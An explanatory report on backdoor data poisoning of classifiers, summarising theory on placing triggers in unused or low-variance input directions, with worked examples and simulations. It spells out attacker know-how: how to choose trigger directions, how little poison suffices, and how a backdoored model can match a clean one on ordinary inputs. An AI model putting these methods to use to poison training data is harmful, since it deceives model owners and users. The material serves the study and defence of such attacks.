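# Backdoor triggers placed in directions that clean training data do not use

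## What are a backdoor, a trigger and an unused direction?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. In a data-poisoning backdoor, the attacker changes only the training data, by adding altered samples, and the model learns the rule from them during ordinary training.

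Some triggers are easy to see, such as a sticker on a road sign. Others are very faint changes to an image. A model can pick up these faint changes partly because clean data often vary little or not at all along some directions in the space of possible inputs. A change along one of these directions can be easy for a model to detect even when it is tiny.

Backdoor poisoning of neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes an attack on a user who outsources training to a dishonest company. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by supplying only a few training samples.

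### One poisoned digit reader

The simplest experiment in *BadNets* uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a handwritten 1 as a 5. They copy some training images of a 1, brighten a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, label the copies "5" and add them to the training set. The target label is 5, the altered copies are the poisoned samples, and their share of the finished training set is the poisoning rate, ρ.

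The network then trains on the ordinary and altered digits together. To reduce its training errors, it has to classify the ordinary digits correctly and also classify a 1 with a lit corner pixel as a 5. Its owner tests it on new, unaltered digits and finds nothing wrong. Once the network is in use, the attacker lights the same pixel on a new 1, and the network classifies it as a 5.

Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The error on clean images never rose more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, which was 99.5% accurate, and for some pairs it fell slightly. On images with the lit pixel, the network departed from the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. (The worst pair was in fact 1 and 5.)

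Those two measurements correspond to the attacker's two aims. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly, should stay the same, because a drop would reveal the attack. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, should be high. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, compute the success rate only over inputs whose true label is not the target. Without this exclusion, a digit classifier with no backdoor would score about 10% with 5 as the target, because about a tenth of the inputs are fives and it would label them correctly.

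A trigger must also leave the true label unchanged, as Manoj and Blum (2021) require in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. If a pen stroke turned a 1 into a real 7, the model would be correct to answer 7.

### What the attacker controls

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the capabilities an attacker needs. For backdoor poisoning, the attacker needs control over some of the training data and over the inputs at test time, in order to apply the trigger. According to NIST, no other class of attack in the literature requires both.

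The attacker in this report can choose only the trigger and the poisoning rate, not the model's architecture, its loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) or its parameters. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023), whose theorems this report refers to repeatedly, places the same limits on the attacker.

The attacker in the digit experiment was somewhat stronger than this, because the attacker was also the trainer. For some digit pairs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust training settings such as the step size before training would converge. The test by Chen and colleagues fits better. Their attacker knew neither the face-recognition model nor its training data, and about 50 poisoned samples in a set of some 600,000, or fewer than one in ten thousand, gave an attack success rate above 90%.

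What the attacker knows is separate from what they control, and papers make very different assumptions about it. Turner and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and training procedure and can draw on similar data, because most practitioners use standard architectures and public datasets are plentiful. Manoj and Blum go further and assume the attacker knows the data distribution and the rule that determines the true labels. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) assume much less in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, where the attacker needs little more than a bound on the size of the inputs, the number of training samples and the details of the training set-up. An attacker who wants to exploit an unused direction must also know where one is, which takes no effort if, for example, a corner of the image is always black.

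### Wrong labels and correct labels

The poisoned 1s above are wrongly labelled poison, because they carry the label "5". The attacker needs access to the labelling process to make this kind of poison, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. If somebody else labels the samples honestly, the attacker can only use clean-label poison, meaning altered samples whose labels are correct.

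The obvious clean-label attack, which lights the corner pixel in images that really show a 5 and leaves the label unchanged, works badly. When Turner and colleagues restricted the standard attack to correctly labelled photographs, only one class exceeded a 50% attack success rate, even at 25% poisoning. A model can classify these images from what they depict, so training does little to link the trigger to the label. Turner and colleagues addressed this by slightly altering the poisoned images to make the depicted object harder to recognise, so that the trigger was easier to learn than the object.

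The term "clean-label" describes only the label, so it doesn't guarantee that the image looks unaltered. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found that some poisoning methods published as clean-label produce visibly distorted images, including one of a cat that is no longer recognisable.

The distinction limits where the theory applies, because the theorems of Manoj and Blum and those in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) cover only wrongly labelled poison. Wang and colleagues poison samples chosen at random from all classes and give them all the target label. With two equally common classes, about half of their poison is therefore correctly labelled. The wrongly labelled half implants the backdoor, which a clean-label attacker would have to do some other way.

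### Triggers as vectors

An MNIST image is a 28 by 28 grid of brightness values, which form a list of 784 numbers. This list is a vector, x, or equivalently a point in a space of d = 784 dimensions. The trigger is a second vector, η, which is added to the image to give x + η. For the lit corner pixel, η is zero everywhere except at that pixel.

The length ‖η‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of η. Dividing η by its length gives the unit direction v, which points the same way as the trigger but has length 1. Separating direction from length is useful because the attacker may use the same direction at two different lengths. The training strength is the trigger's length in the poisoned training samples, and the test strength is its length in the inputs under attack. Flynn and colleagues observe that practical limits, such as the size of a sticker, usually restrict the test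 strength, while the attacker is free to choose the training strength.

The theory treats a trigger as a fixed vector added to the input. This describes a lit pixel on a black background exactly, but it describes a sticker on a road sign only roughly, because the sticker covers what is beneath it and so changes each photograph differently.

The dot product of two vectors, written x·v, multiplies each entry of x by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. When v has length one, x·v is the distance that x reaches along v. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. A linear classifier, the simplest kind of model, bases its decision on the sign of x·w, where w is a vector of learned weights.

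### Two ways to build a poisoned sample

Most of the theory uses the same kind of poison as the digit example, a clean sample x shifted to x + η and given the target label. Manoj and Blum, Wang and colleagues, and Flynn and colleagues all use this shifted sample.

Peinemann and colleagues add exactly one poisoned sample to the training set. The sample is r·v, the trigger direction v multiplied by a training strength r, and contains no clean image. In the digit example, it would be a black square with one lit dot, labelled "5". At test time, both constructions work the same way, with the attacker adding a multiple of the trigger direction to an ordinary input.

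The two constructions differ in whether the trigger has to outweigh evidence for the correct label. A linear classifier gives a shifted sample the score x·w + η·w. If x is an image of a 1, x·w favours the correct label, and η·w has to outweigh it before the sample fits its false label. A standalone sample has the score r(v·w), with no opposing term. Its label is also not clearly false, since a black square with a dot in it is not a picture of any digit. A result about how much poison suffices under one construction therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

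### Points on a line

An unused direction is easiest to see in two dimensions. Four clean points lie on the horizontal axis at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The two on the left belong to one class and the two on the right to another. The attacker wants points from the left class to receive the right class's label, and chooses an upward shift of 0.1 as the trigger.

The point at −2 moves to (−2, 0.1) and the point at −1 moves to (−1, 0.1). A horizontal cut at height 0.05 now has every clean point below it and every poisoned point above it. A standalone sample at (0, 0.1) also falls above the cut. A shift of 0.001 would work equally well, with the cut at 0.0005. A sideways shift of 0.1 would achieve very little by comparison, because it would move the first point to −1.9, still on the line and close to clean points with the opposite label.

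Wang and colleagues illustrate small triggers with this same picture of data on a horizontal axis. The picture shows that a separating rule exists. We need a proof to determine whether training finds such a rule and preserves the answers on clean points, and the next section gives one.

The horizontal line is an example of a subspace, which is a flat set through the origin that contains every multiple of its points and every sum of them. A plane through the origin in three dimensions is another. When clean data fill an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, there are d − s mutually orthogonal directions at right angles to all of it. Manoj and Blum place their trigger in these directions. This also works when the flat set does not pass through the origin. If all four points were at height 5, a small upward shift would still set the poisoned points apart, because every clean point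 would have the same height. Peinemann and colleagues do require the shared value to be zero, but subtracting the average from the data beforehand achieves this.

An unused direction is one along which all clean data have the same value. The usual way to check is to compute the variance of x·v over the clean points, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the variance is 2.5 along the horizontal, 1.25 along a diagonal at 45 degrees, and zero along the vertical. A direction along which clean data vary only slightly is a low-variance direction. Real measurements with some noise more often have low-variance directions than unused ones.

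The covariance matrix C lets us find unused directions without trying every direction in the 784-dimensional space. It is a square table that records how each pair of coordinates varies together, and the variance along any unit direction v is v·(Cv). Multiplying certain directions by C only scales them, so Cv = λv for some number λ. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along them. The data vary least along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and a direction is unused if its eigenvalue is exactly zero.

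Eigenvectors also reveal unused directions that checking pixels one at a time would miss. Suppose two neighbouring pixels vary from image to image but always match in brightness. Clean images use both pixels, but they never vary along the direction that brightens one and darkens the other by the same amount.

### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

People often describe image data as lying on a "low-dimensional manifold", meaning that a few underlying quantities, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of the pen, account for most of the variation. The data can still vary along many directions, because the manifold may be curved.

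A circle is one-dimensional, because a single number, the angle, fixes a point on it, but it can still use every direction in the two-dimensional plane it lies in. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of one half along every direction. A trigger that moves each point up by 0.1 leaves the top point 0.1 away from the circle, but the far-right point only about 0.005 away. A flexible enough model might still learn the trigger, but a single straight line can no longer separate triggered points from clean ones, as it could when the clean data lay on a line.

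Adding dimensions does not guarantee an unused direction. The curve of points (t, t², t³, …, tᵈ) is one-dimensional, because the single number t fixes a point's position. A direction v is unused only if the sum v₁t + v₂t² + … stays constant as t changes, which requires every entry of v to be zero. The curve therefore uses every direction, however large d is. By contrast, if the circle were drawn on a flat sheet in a three-dimensional room, the direction perpendicular to the sheet would be unused.

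Peinemann and colleagues list images that occupy only a lower-dimensional manifold among the cases where an unused direction might exist. This is correct when the manifold fits inside a flat subspace smaller than the whole space, but not in general. The low-rank embedding that Wang and colleagues give as their condition does lie in such a subspace. Checking whether an actual dataset has an unused direction requires computing the eigenvalues.

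## Why can a model learn the trigger and stay the same on clean data?

Clean data place no constraint on a linear model's weight along an unused direction v. If the owner has centred the data so that every clean input has the value 0 along v, the weight along v is multiplied by zero on every clean input and adds nothing to the score, however large the weight is. A poisoned sample with a nonzero value along v can therefore set that weight, and the clean samples do not counteract it. For one standard way of training a linear classifier, this result is exact and has a short proof.

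### Splitting the weights

Let w be the classifier's weights and let b = w·v be the weight along v. Subtracting bv from w leaves a vector a at right angles to v, so w = a + bv. Since v·x = 0 for a clean input x, its score is

w·x = a·x + b(v·x) = a·x.

Only a affects the scores of clean inputs. A standalone poisoned sample rv, where r is the training strength, has the score br. Only b affects this score, because a·v = 0.

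Peinemann and colleagues analyse the training objective of a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x)),

where the sum runs over all training samples and y is the label, +1 or −1. Each term in the sum is a hinge loss. It is zero when the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, and the constant C sets how much the losses count relative to that penalty.

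Because a and v are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖w‖² = ‖a‖² + b². With one poisoned sample rv, labelled +1, the objective falls apart into a clean objective,

½‖a‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y(a·x)), summed over clean samples only,

and a poison objective,

½b² + C · max(0, 1 − br).

They share no variables, so minimising their sum means minimising each separately. Without poison, training would minimise only the clean objective, and b would be zero because any other value would raise the penalty without lowering any loss. The clean objective has only one minimum, so the poisoned model's weights are exactly the clean model's weights plus a multiple of v.

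### A worked example

Set C = 1 and take four clean points in three dimensions. The points (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have the label +1, and (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) have the label −1. The third coordinate is unused. Training on these points gives the weights (1, 0, 0), so the score of an input is its first coordinate.

The attacker adds the sample (0, 0, 2) with the label +1. The poison objective is ½b² + max(0, 1 − 2b), which equals 1 at b = 0, about 0.53 at b = 0.25, 0.125 at b = 0.5 and 0.5 at b = 1. The minimum is at b = 0.5, where the poisoned sample scores 1 and its loss is zero. A larger b would only increase the penalty. The poisoned model therefore has the weights (1, 0, 0.5).

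A new input at (−3, 1, 0) scores −3 under both models. To flip its label in the poisoned model, the attacker has to raise the third coordinate by 6. This brings the score to −3 + 0.5 × 6 = 0, which Peinemann and colleagues count as positive. The clean model has no weight on the third coordinate, so its score stays at −3 whatever the attacker adds there.

The test strength in this example is three times the training strength. An unused direction is not enough to make a small trigger work, because the penalty on large weights limits the weight in that direction. Peinemann and colleagues show that a training strength above 1/√C guarantees that the model learns the poisoned sample, and the training strength of 2 used here is above that threshold. If the attacker had used a poisoned sample of length 0.1, the third weight would be only 0.1, and the same input would need a shift of 30.

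### Identical outputs on clean data

Peinemann and colleagues prove the general result for this classifier and for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and its error is the squared difference from the label. If clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned sample, the best model trained with that sample and the best model trained without it are "functionally equivalent" on clean data, meaning they give the same output for every clean input.

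This is stronger than equal clean accuracy, since two equally accurate models can make mistakes on different inputs. An owner who compared these two models would see identical outputs on any clean input. Their weights differ, though, and someone who inspected them might notice. Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether a defender could detect the poisoned sample.

The proof also works for regression, because it requires only that each sample's loss depend on the weights through the score alone and that the penalty be a squared length, which Pythagoras' theorem can split. The weights themselves would differ under squared error. In the example above, the clean model's first weight would be 8/9 instead of 1. Adding the poisoned sample would again change only the third weight, this time to 4/9 instead of 1/2, and the model would predict 8/9 for that sample, slightly below its label of 1.

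To check the theorems numerically, Peinemann and colleagues added a feature to their datasets and set it to 0 in every clean sample. They trained linear models with and without a poisoned sample that used the new feature, then compared the models' outputs on 100 random test inputs, to two decimal places. The total difference was zero in every setting. This confirms that ordinary training software gets close enough to the optimum for the theorem to apply. It does not show that real datasets have unused directions, because the researchers added this one themselves.

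### When the poison contains a clean image

The exact result depends on the standalone sample. A shifted sample x + rv has the score a·x + br, so its loss depends on both a and b, and the objective no longer splits into separate parts for a and b.

The same four clean points show the effect if C is 0.1, which makes the penalty count for more. Clean training gives the weights (0.4, 0, 0). Adding the standalone sample (0, 0, 2) changes them to (0.4, 0, 0.2), and clean scores stay the same, as the theorem implies. If the attacker instead takes the clean point (−1, 1, 0), raises its third coordinate to 2 and labels the result +1, the weights become (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The score of the input (0.2, −1, 0), which carries no trigger, then falls from 0.08 under the clean model to −0.04, so its label changes.

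A stronger trigger in training does less damage to accuracy on clean data. If the attacker raises the third coordinate to 10, the weights are about (0.386, 0.014, 0.137), and the input at (0.2, −1, 0) gets its original label back. The model can fit the poisoned sample with a modest weight along the trigger, so the other weights change little. Flynn and colleagues found the same tendency on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. At a fixed poisoning rate, a linear classifier's clean accuracy rose steadily with the trigger's strength in training.

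Clean accuracy can also stay nearly the same because extra errors on one class are offset by fewer errors on the other. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a model trained on Gaussian clusters, with a trigger at right angles to the direction that separates the classes (after rescaling for the spread of the data). The poison moves the model's boundary closer to one clean class and further from the other by equal amounts. For a small poisoning rate ρ, clean accuracy therefore changes by an amount at most proportional to ρ².

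### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum prove a result for shifted poison that covers many more kinds of model, but it guarantees only low clean error, not identical outputs. They consider two classes, each at least 2% of the data, and assume that some rule available to the model labels every input correctly. Their learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means it picks any available rule that makes as few training errors as possible, with no penalty on large weights.

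The model computes a list of features from each input and takes the sign of their weighted sum. The features could be pixel values or products of pixel values. Suppose some features are zero on all clean data. The trigger has to make at least one of these features nonzero, always with the same sign, and leave the other features unchanged.

Manoj and Blum then construct a rule that fits both the clean and the poisoned training samples. Let R be the largest absolute score that the correct rule gives to any clean training sample, and let m be the smallest value of the unused feature among the poisoned samples, assumed positive. The new rule is the correct rule plus a weight of 2R/m on the unused feature, with the same sign as the target label. The feature is zero on clean inputs, so their scores don't change. On a poisoned sample, the correct rule contributes at most R against the target label,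 and the unused feature contributes at least 2R in favour of it.

This shows that a suitable rule exists, but the learner might pick a different one that also makes no training errors. A standard theorem of learning theory covers this case. Given enough samples, any rule from a sufficiently simple class that makes no training errors will probably make few errors on new data of the same kind. Manoj and Blum apply the theorem separately to clean and triggered inputs, and conclude that whichever such rule the learner picks will probably have high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the complexity of the class, not on the size of the clean dataset.

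For a linear classifier whose clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, a shift of any length at right angles to that subspace can serve as the trigger. If R is 3 and the trigger has length 0.001, the rule needs a weight of 6,000, which is possible because this learner does not penalize large weights. The support vector machine in the worked example does penalize them, and when C = 1, one standalone sample can never push its third weight above 1. Manoj and Blum prove that a learner with bounded weights and a required safety margin cannot fit sufficiently short triggers without error.

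Stating the theorem in terms of features also extends it to data that do not lie in a flat subspace. Points on the unit circle use every direction in the plane, but the feature x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero at all of them, so a classifier with quadratic features has an unused feature while a linear classifier has none. The theorem still does not cover shifting these points by a fixed vector, because the shift also changes features that the clean data use.

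### Why a random direction often works

An attacker who does not know the clean subspace can pick a direction at random. The squared entries of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so for a random vector each averages 1/d. This holds for any set of perpendicular axes, so if s of them span the clean subspace, an average of s/d of the vector's squared length lies inside it. If s = 8 and d = 800, the part inside has a length of about 0.1 and the part outside about 0.995.

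The outside part acts as the trigger, and it is nonzero for almost any random direction when s is less than d. The inside part is unwanted because it moves the input among ordinary clean data and could change its true label. Let γ be the margin, the smallest distance from a clean point to the boundary between the true classes. If the inside part is shorter than γ, the true label stays the same.

Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger of length 1 meets this requirement with probability at least 1 − δ when d is at least of order s·log(s/δ)/γ². Their proof requires each of the trigger's s coordinates inside the subspace to be at most γ/√s, so that their squares add up to at most γ². The logarithm appears because all s coordinates must meet this bound at once.

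*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) later lowered the requirement on d by bounding the length of the inside part directly. Now d must be at least of order (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 100 and δ = 0.01, the old expression s·log(s/δ) is about 921 and the new expression s + log(1/δ) is about 105. The theorems leave their constant factors unspecified, so an attacker can use these figures to compare how the requirements grow, but not to determine whether a particular d is large enough.

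In both versions, halving the margin γ quadruples the required dimension, because the inside part of the trigger has to be half as long.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum generalise the idea of an unused feature with a quantity they call memorization capacity. It measures how many extra sets of inputs can be labelled arbitrarily by models in a class without changing the labels on clean data. More exactly, it is the largest number k for which there are k disjoint, nonempty sets of inputs such that, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to assign one of the two labels to each set, some model in the class gives those labels and also labels clean data correctly with probability 1.

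In the worked example, suppose we add 6 to the third coordinate of every clean point labeled −1. With a large positive weight on that coordinate, the model labels all the raised points +1. With a weight of zero, it still labels them −1. Neither choice affects the clean points, so the capacity is at least 1.

If clean data spans s of d dimensions, a linear classifier can give each of the d − s unused directions its own weight. These directions are at right angles to each other, so the weights don't interfere, and the classifier's capacity is at least d − s. An attacker can therefore plant several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. If clean images spanned 700 of 784 dimensions, there would be room for at least 84 backdoors.

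Memorization capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, the two are equal when every clean input sits at the origin. The clean data then use no directions, so s is zero and both quantities equal d.

Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor of the kind they define exists if the capacity, counting only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce, is at least 1, and that none exists if it is zero. The second result holds because a backdoor must not reduce accuracy on clean data. If 2% of clean inputs fell in the region that triggered inputs occupy, and their true label differed from the target, a model that gave the whole region the target label would be wrong on at least 2% of clean inputs. A backdoor that avoids any such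 loss therefore needs a region with zero probability under the clean data. But then the class contains one rule that gives the region the target label and another that gives it the correct label, and both are right on clean data, so the capacity is at least 1.

### Data that leave no room

Manoj and Blum also give a case where the capacity is zero. The clean data lie in a convex body, such as a solid ball or cube, and have some probability of landing in every small region of it. The model and the correct rule are both linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin.

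A disc in the plane shows why this leaves no room for a backdoor. Suppose the points are spread evenly over the disc and the true boundary is a vertical line through its centre. Any other line through the centre puts two wedges on the wrong side. A tilt of one degree misclassifies about 0.56% of clean points, and a smaller tilt misclassifies fewer, but always some. Only the correct rule makes no errors on clean data, so a model cannot store a second rule without misclassifying some clean points.

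Vulnerability depends on the combination of model and data. If clean data fill an s-dimensional ball inside a d-dimensional space, a linear classifier on all d coordinates has a capacity of at least d − s. If the owner describes the same points with only s coordinates, the capacity is zero. The task and the correct answers are the same in both cases, and the extra coordinates only add weights that the task does not need.

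Data that cover the whole input space do not guarantee safety if the model is more flexible than the task requires. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct rule switches its answer once. A model allowed to switch five times can use the other four switches to isolate two points and give them any label, so the capacity is at least 2. This is a weak backdoor, though, because the trigger would have to turn every input into one of those exact points.

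### What the theorems assume

Manoj and Blum assume that the clean labels contain no errors and that the model can reproduce all of them. Real datasets rarely meet this condition, but in the linear case the attack does not depend on it. If some clean labels are wrong, the learner can still use the unused direction to fit all the poisoned examples without adding errors on the clean data, so a rule with the fewest training errors will fit them all. The sample sizes in the theorem would have to change, and memorization capacity would have to be defined by comparison with something other than a perfectly correct rule.

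The assumption that the learner only minimises training error matters more for small triggers, because it allows the weight on an unused feature to be as large as necessary. Most practical training limits weights, either through an explicit penalty or by stopping early. Peinemann and colleagues include a penalty, so their guarantee requires a minimum training strength, but they assume that training reaches the exact optimum of a linear model.

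The impossibility result also requires clean data right up to the true boundary. Suppose the disc had radius 1 and an empty strip reaching about 0.02 to either side of the vertical line. The model could then tilt its boundary by one degree without misclassifying any clean point. The tilted boundary gives a little weight to the vertical direction, so a long enough vertical shift would move every left-class point into the right class. The shift would have to be about 57 times the radius of the disc, far outside the range of clean data.

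Any finite training set leaves such a gap, although the gap shrinks as the owner collects more data. Manoj and Blum exclude backdoors that rely on this gap by requiring an attack to work for clean datasets of every size.

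## Which direction works best when none is fully unused?

Noise usually gives real data at least a little variance in every direction. A trigger then moves inputs to where some clean inputs also lie, and the model has to give the same answer to both. How much this overlap hinders the attacker depends on the trigger's direction. For Gaussian data, the best direction in theory is the one along which clean inputs vary least.

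### Why overlap hurts both aims

Suppose that clean and triggered inputs are equally dense in some region, and that all the clean inputs there belong to the non-target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.2, 80% of the training samples in that region are clean and have the non-target label. A model that predicts the majority label will then give every input there the non-target label, including the triggered ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.6, it will give them all the target label, including the clean ones. No poisoning rate lets the attacker keep the model accurate on clean inputs in that region and also make the trigger work there.

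The proofs of Wang and colleagues make this exact. Let p(x) be the density of clean non-target inputs at a point x, t(x) the density of triggered inputs, and m(x) the density of the whole poisoned training set. With unlimited data, a learner would estimate the probability of the non-target label at x as (1 − ρ)p(x)/m(x). This is too low for clean inputs and too high for triggered ones, which should never receive the non-target label. The average error is ρJ on clean inputs and (1 − ρ)J on triggered inputs, where

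J = ∫ p(x)t(x)/m(x) dx.

The same overlap J appears in both errors. If no point has both clean non-target inputs and triggered inputs, J and both errors are zero. Overlap between triggered inputs and clean inputs of the target class adds to neither error, because those clean inputs already have the label the attacker wants.

Xian and the same co-authors had proposed a related idea in 2023, the adaptability hypothesis, that a good backdoor should change a model's predicted values very little. According to Wang and colleagues, Xian's group also recommended triggered data far from clean data in probability, but did not quantify how well a given attack would work.

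### The risk bounds, term by term

Wang and colleagues measure a model's risk, which is its average loss when they compare its estimated probabilities with the correct ones. If the loss is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, their upper bounds simplify to

clean risk ≤ (E + T)/(1 − ρ)

triggered risk ≤ (E + T)/ρ.

E, the ordinary learning error, is the poisoned model's average error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data it trained on. For many standard methods, E shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. T depends only on the trigger and the clean data, so more samples do not reduce it.

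At poisoning rate ρ, clean inputs make up a share 1 − ρ of the mixture. The learning error E therefore adds at most E/(1 − ρ) to the clean risk, which happens when all of the error falls on clean inputs. Similarly, it adds at most E/ρ to the triggered risk. If E is 0.01 and ρ is 0.05, these limits are about 0.011 for the clean risk and 0.2 for the triggered risk.

T, the tail of the clean data along the trigger's direction v, is the probability that a clean input lies at least ‖η‖/4 from its class mean along v, taken for whichever of the two classes makes it larger.

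The quarter comes from halving the trigger's length twice. The first halving places a boundary half a trigger length from the mean of the non-target class. A clean input of that class crosses the boundary only if it lies at least ‖η‖/2 from the mean. A triggered input fails to cross only if it started at least ‖η‖/2 from the mean on the opposite side. The second halving accounts for the target class, whose mean along v may be different.

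That room is limited, so the theorem requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the signed distance along v from the mean of the target class to the mean of the other class. A trigger at right angles to the line between the means meets this condition at any length, and so does one that points towards the target class. A trigger that points from the target class towards the other class has to be long, because it moves inputs with the target label into the region where clean inputs have the other label.

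### The smallest-variance direction

For Gaussian data, T depends on a single quantity, the trigger's standardised length. This is its length divided by the standard deviation of the clean data along its direction, L = ‖η‖/σ. If Z is a standard normal variable, then

T = 2·P(Z ≥ L/4).

At a fixed length ‖η‖, the attacker makes T smallest by choosing the direction with the smallest σ. To find it, write v as a combination of the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. Since v has length 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The variance along v is

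σ² = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …,

where the λs are the eigenvalues. This weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest eigenvalue, and it reaches that value when v is the corresponding eigenvector. The covariance here is the one within each class, which Wang and colleagues assume is the same for both classes.

The theorem by Wang and colleagues states that the smallest-variance eigenvector of the covariance matrix C minimises the risks, but their proof shows only that it minimises upper bounds on them. They also give lower bounds, which depend on the density of clean data around the point to which the trigger moves the class mean, and the same eigenvector minimises that density. (The printed proof refers to minimising η·(C⁻¹η), but this eigenvector maximises that quantity, so the wording is presumably a slip.) If both bounds are lowest in the same direction, that is good evidence for it, but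 the true risk can lie anywhere between them and could be slightly lower in another direction.

Wang and colleagues note that the argument also works for non-Gaussian data, as long as the density falls steadily with distance from the class mean. The best direction is then the one in which the density falls fastest, which may not be the direction of smallest variance. Suppose clean values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 along one direction, giving a variance of about 0.33. Along a second direction, 99% of them are 0 and the rest are 5 or −5, giving a variance of about 0.25. For a trigger of length 8, T is the chance that a value is at least 2 from the mean. This chance is zero along the first direction and 1% along the second, even though the second has the smaller variance.

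### A simulation with two explanations

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data in two dimensions. The non-target class had its mean at (−3, 0) and the target class at (3, 0). Both had a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Each training set had 100 samples and a poisoning rate of 0.2. The model was a kernel smoother, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of nearby training points, with closer points weighted more. The researchers tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles, and repeated every run 20 times with 1,000 test inputs.

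The angle is measured from the line that runs from the target class's mean to the other mean. For each angle, the table gives the variance, the standardised length and the shortest trigger that the theorem covers.

| Angle | Variance along the trigger | Standardised length of a trigger of length 3 | Shortest trigger the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 1.7 | 24 |
| 45° | 1.75 | 2.3 | 17 |
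| 90° | 0.5 | 4.2 | any length |
| 135° | 1.75 | 2.3 | any length |
| 180° | 3 | 1.7 | any length |

A trigger of length 3 is thus 1.7 standard deviations long on the horizontal axis and 4.2 on the vertical axis. A class therefore overlaps less with a copy of itself when the trigger shifts the copy vertically. With a boundary halfway between the two groups, about 19% of each falls on the wrong side after a horizontal shift, compared with only 1.7% after a vertical one.

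Errors on triggered inputs varied a lot with the angle and were lowest at 90°, as the theorem predicts. Errors on clean inputs varied less but were higher at small angles. Longer triggers reduced both kinds of error.

The vertical axis is both the direction of smallest variance and the only direction at right angles to the line between the class means. A vertical trigger might therefore work well because clean data vary little in that direction, or because it does not move inputs from one class towards the other. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but adding a third dimension with a different variance would have made this possible.

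Part of the result must come from the positions of the classes, because the variance is the same at 0° and 180° and so cannot explain the higher clean error at small angles. The theorem also does not apply at 0° and 45°, because even the longest trigger was far too short. Where it does apply, the bounds are loose. For the vertical trigger of length 3, T is about 0.29, so the bound on the triggered risk is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The simulation supports the theorem's ranking of directions, but it does not test the size of the bounds.

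### Keeping the trigger at right angles to the class difference

Flynn and colleagues remove this ambiguity in a proof for regularised linear classifiers. Their two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix C. They assume that the trigger direction v is nearly perpendicular to μ, Cμ, C²μ and so on. If v is an eigenvector of C, it only needs to be nearly perpendicular to μ. They argue that this assumption is mild because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. With the angle fixed, any remaining difference between directions comes from the covariance.

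Unlike Wang and colleagues, who fix the number of dimensions and let the number of samples grow without limit, they also let the two grow in proportion. This suits image data better. Their CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, use about 9,600 training images with 3,072 values each.

For squared loss, they derive a formula for b, the average weight that the model learns along the trigger. If r is the training strength, then to a close approximation

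b = A·g·r / (B + D·g·r²).

A, B and D are positive and do not depend on the trigger's direction, which enters only through g. Dividing the top and bottom by g gives b = A·r/(B/g + D·r²), so a larger g always means a larger weight. For an eigenvector with variance s²,

g = 1/(q + τs²),

where q is the strength of the penalty on large weights and τ is a positive number that does not depend on the trigger. For any other direction, g is a weighted average of these values. It is therefore largest along the eigenvector with the smallest variance.

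The formula for g also connects this result to unused directions, where s² is zero and only the penalty q limits the weight. When s² is positive, the variance acts like an extra penalty on weight along v, because that weight adds noise to the scores of clean inputs.

Flynn and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data with 300 dimensions, 5,000 samples and a poisoning rate of 0.2. They kept the trigger at right angles to the class difference and changed only the variance along the trigger's direction. The learned weights matched the theory and fell as the variance rose. With these settings and a training strength of 1, the formula gives a weight of about 0.26 when the variance is 0.2 and about 0.09 when it is 1.8. At a training strength of 4, the weights for the same variances are about 0.25 and 0.18, so direction matters less when the training trigger is strong.

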